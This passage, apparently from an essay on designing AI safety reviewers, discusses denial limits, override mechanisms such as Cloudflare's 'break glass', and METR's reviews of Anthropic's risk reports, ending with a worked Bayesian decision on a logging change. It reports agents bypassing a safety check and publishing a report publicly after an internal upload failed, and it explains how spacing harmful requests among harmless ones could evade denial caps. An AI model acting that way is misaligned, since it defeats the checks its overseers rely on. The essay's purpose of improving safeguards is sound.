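Real attempts aren't independent. A reviewer that always repeated its first verdict would let through 10% of harmful actions no matter how often the agent tried. But an agent that reads the reason for each denial and changes its request may succeed more often than the table suggests, because it learns what the reviewer looks for. Agents do look for ways around obstacles. In one of Anthropic's examples, a command to release software failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. In another, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public website.

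How a limit counts denials also affects whether an agent can get around it. In Codex, any review that doesn't end in a denial resets the count of consecutive denials. An agent that mixed harmful requests with harmless ones could make ten harmful attempts before the second limit stopped it, and at a 9.7% miss rate, the chance of at least one getting through would be 64%. If it spaced the attempts widely enough, it would never reach either limit. Anthropic closes this gap by capping total denials per session. OpenAI also monitors for agents that try to game the reviewer.

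Approving work automatically after a fixed number of rounds, such as seven, is worse than allowing unlimited attempts, because an author could get any defective change approved by resubmitting it, without needing luck. The rule would also favour the worst defects, since one that nobody can fix is more likely to survive seven rounds than one that takes an afternoon to fix. Permanently rejecting work after seven rounds would have the opposite fault, because an obstructive reviewer could get any change rejected by repeating its objections.

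The calculation isn't a reason to fault an author who fixes the defect between attempts, because the review is meant to lead to approval once the defect is fixed.

Handing a decision to a person works only if that person pays attention, and people rarely do when requests are constant. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Still, handovers should be rare enough for someone to read each one. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than without it.

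### Overrides

At Cloudflare, a human reviewer can comment "break glass" to make the system approve a code change regardless of what the AI reviewer found. The company wanted to be able to release urgent fixes and keep working if the AI provider had an outage, and it records each use of the override.

Engineers used this override on 288 changes in a month, the 0.6% mentioned earlier. The share of blocks they overrode is probably higher, because the 0.6% is a share of all changes, most of which the AI reviewer presumably never blocked. If the reviewer would have blocked 5% of changes, and every override was used on one of those, then engineers overrode 12% of the blocks. The true share could be lower, because the system looks for the comment before the review starts, so some of the 288 changes might have passed anyway. To judge whether the overrides were wise, one would need to know how many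 of those changes later caused trouble.

Cloudflare acknowledges that its AI reviewers often lack information about why a system is designed as it is, can't confirm that other systems have adapted to a change, and do poorly with bugs that depend on exact timing. For instance, they can detect a missing lock, but not every way a system could get stuck. Anyone who overrides an objection about any of these should know that part of the system well, and should also be wary of relying on the AI's approval there.

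OpenAI's override is much narrower. A user can approve one denied action for one retry, and the approval doesn't extend to similar actions. The retry goes back to the reviewer along with the user's approval, but the reviewer can still deny it if company policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial. Anthropic has a comparable category of actions that the classifier should never approve, including sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

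The logging company could copy both ideas. The manager could overrule the demand for signatures, but only someone more senior could allow access keys in the log. An override should cover one objection to one version, and the record should include who accepted the risk, on what evidence, and what would reopen the question. For round seven, the manager might write: "No log, including the old one, can survive the loss of every disk, and the standard doesn't require it. We'll reopen this if we start keeping copies at a second site."

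### Blocks that should stand

A reviewer can be right to keep blocking even if the author has done everything possible. Suppose the standard for testing a dangerous model forbids any outside connection, but the author's plan is to measure how well the model attacks websites on the open internet. No revision of that plan can pass. The company can build imitation websites inside the closed network, give up the test or change the standard openly, but the reviewer shouldn't approve the plan as it is.

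In other cases the work may be safe but nobody can show it yet. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, raised an objection of this kind when it reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Its reviewers were people and had no power to block anything, but an AI safety reviewer could raise the same objection. The report argues that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Two of the argument's eight main claims are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that the company had failed to notice.

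In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change the review's conclusions.

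A reviewer can accept a conclusion and still reject the argument for it. The grounds for an approval matter for the next decision. An approval given mainly because a model isn't capable enough to do great harm should lapse when a more capable model arrives, while one based on strong safeguards might last longer.

METR had raised a similar objection before. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report didn't adequately support the claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR then published an updated review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and kept the objection.

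For the August report, METR had extensive private data on the same subject. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but adds that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Giving the reviewer more evidence may therefore do more to answer an objection about evidence than rewriting the argument.

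Some of the missing evidence may not exist. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. A reviewer could therefore truthfully object to every safety claim about a very capable model, and from outside this would look just like holding the model to a standard that nobody can meet.

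If the reviewer can name a feasible test that would settle the objection, the block should stand until someone has run it. If nobody can name one, more rounds of review won't help, and the principal has to decide whether to accept a risk that nobody can measure. If the harm could be irreversible, I expect most people would want the block to stand. But that could delay useful work, including safety research, for years, which is a good reason to look for a narrower version of the work that doesn't depend on the missing evidence.

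### The decision on the logging change

The manager still doesn't know whether the logging change is safe. There are three possible explanations for the latest rejections:

- The change still has a serious defect.
- The change is sound, and the reviewer rejects most sound work.
- The change is sound, and a normally reliable reviewer is wrong about it.

Rounds five to seven produced no verified breach, but nobody has run the full-load test, so the manager starts with chances of 30%, 40% and 30%. The manager then collects three results: the reviewer rejects most of the acceptable controls, a different model finds no verifiable breach in the latest version, and an engineer runs the full-load test and loses no entries.

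The manager has to estimate how likely each result would be under each explanation:

| Result | Serious defect | Sound change, reviewer rejects most sound work | Sound change, reliable reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects most acceptable controls | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| Different model finds no verified breach | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Full-load test loses no entries | 20% | 98% | 98% |

The first row gives a 40% chance of a serious defect because a reviewer that rejects nearly everything will sometimes be reviewing defective work. The last row allows for defects that the test wouldn't reveal and a test that fails by accident.

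Bayes' rule says to multiply each starting chance by the chance of the result, then divide by the total. For the controls, the products are 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, which add up to 0.47. The chance of a serious defect is now 0.12/0.47, or 26%. The other results work the same way:

| Explanation | Start | After the controls | After the different model | If the load test passes | If the load test fails |
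|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious defect | 30% | 26% | 12% | 3% | 85% |
| Sound change, reviewer rejects most sound work | 40% | 68% | 80% | 89% | 14% |
| Sound change, reliable reviewer | 30% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 1% |

Suppose releasing a defective change would lose the company 3,000 minutes of work, and keeping the block would lose the equivalent of 150 minutes through storage and delay. The manager should then approve the change if the chance of a serious defect is below 150/3,000, or 5%. Before the load test, the chance is 12%, so the manager should keep the block. After the test passes, the chance is 3%, so the manager should approve the change. If the test had failed, the manager should have upheld the block, even though the reviewer had spent two of its last three rounds on demands outside the standard.

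The controls have little effect on whether to approve the change. Suppose the reviewer had approved most of them instead, a result with a 60%, 20% and 90% chance under the three explanations. After a passed load test, the chance of a serious defect would be 4%, still low enough to approve the change. But the most likely explanation (74%) would be that a reliable reviewer was wrong this once, so the company could keep it. With the actual results in the table, the company should approve the change and either replace the reviewer or correct and retest it.

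The approval depends on some uncertain estimates. If the different model has the same blind spots as the first and would miss a serious defect 80% of the time instead of 40%, the chance of a defect after a passed test is 5.3%, just above the threshold for approval. The estimate of harm matters even more. If missing entries could hide a misbehaving agent and lose the company 30,000 minutes, the threshold falls to 0.5%, and a passed load test is no longer enough. The manager could then approve the change on condition that the old log keeps running alongside the new one, so that the company can recover any entries the new one loses.
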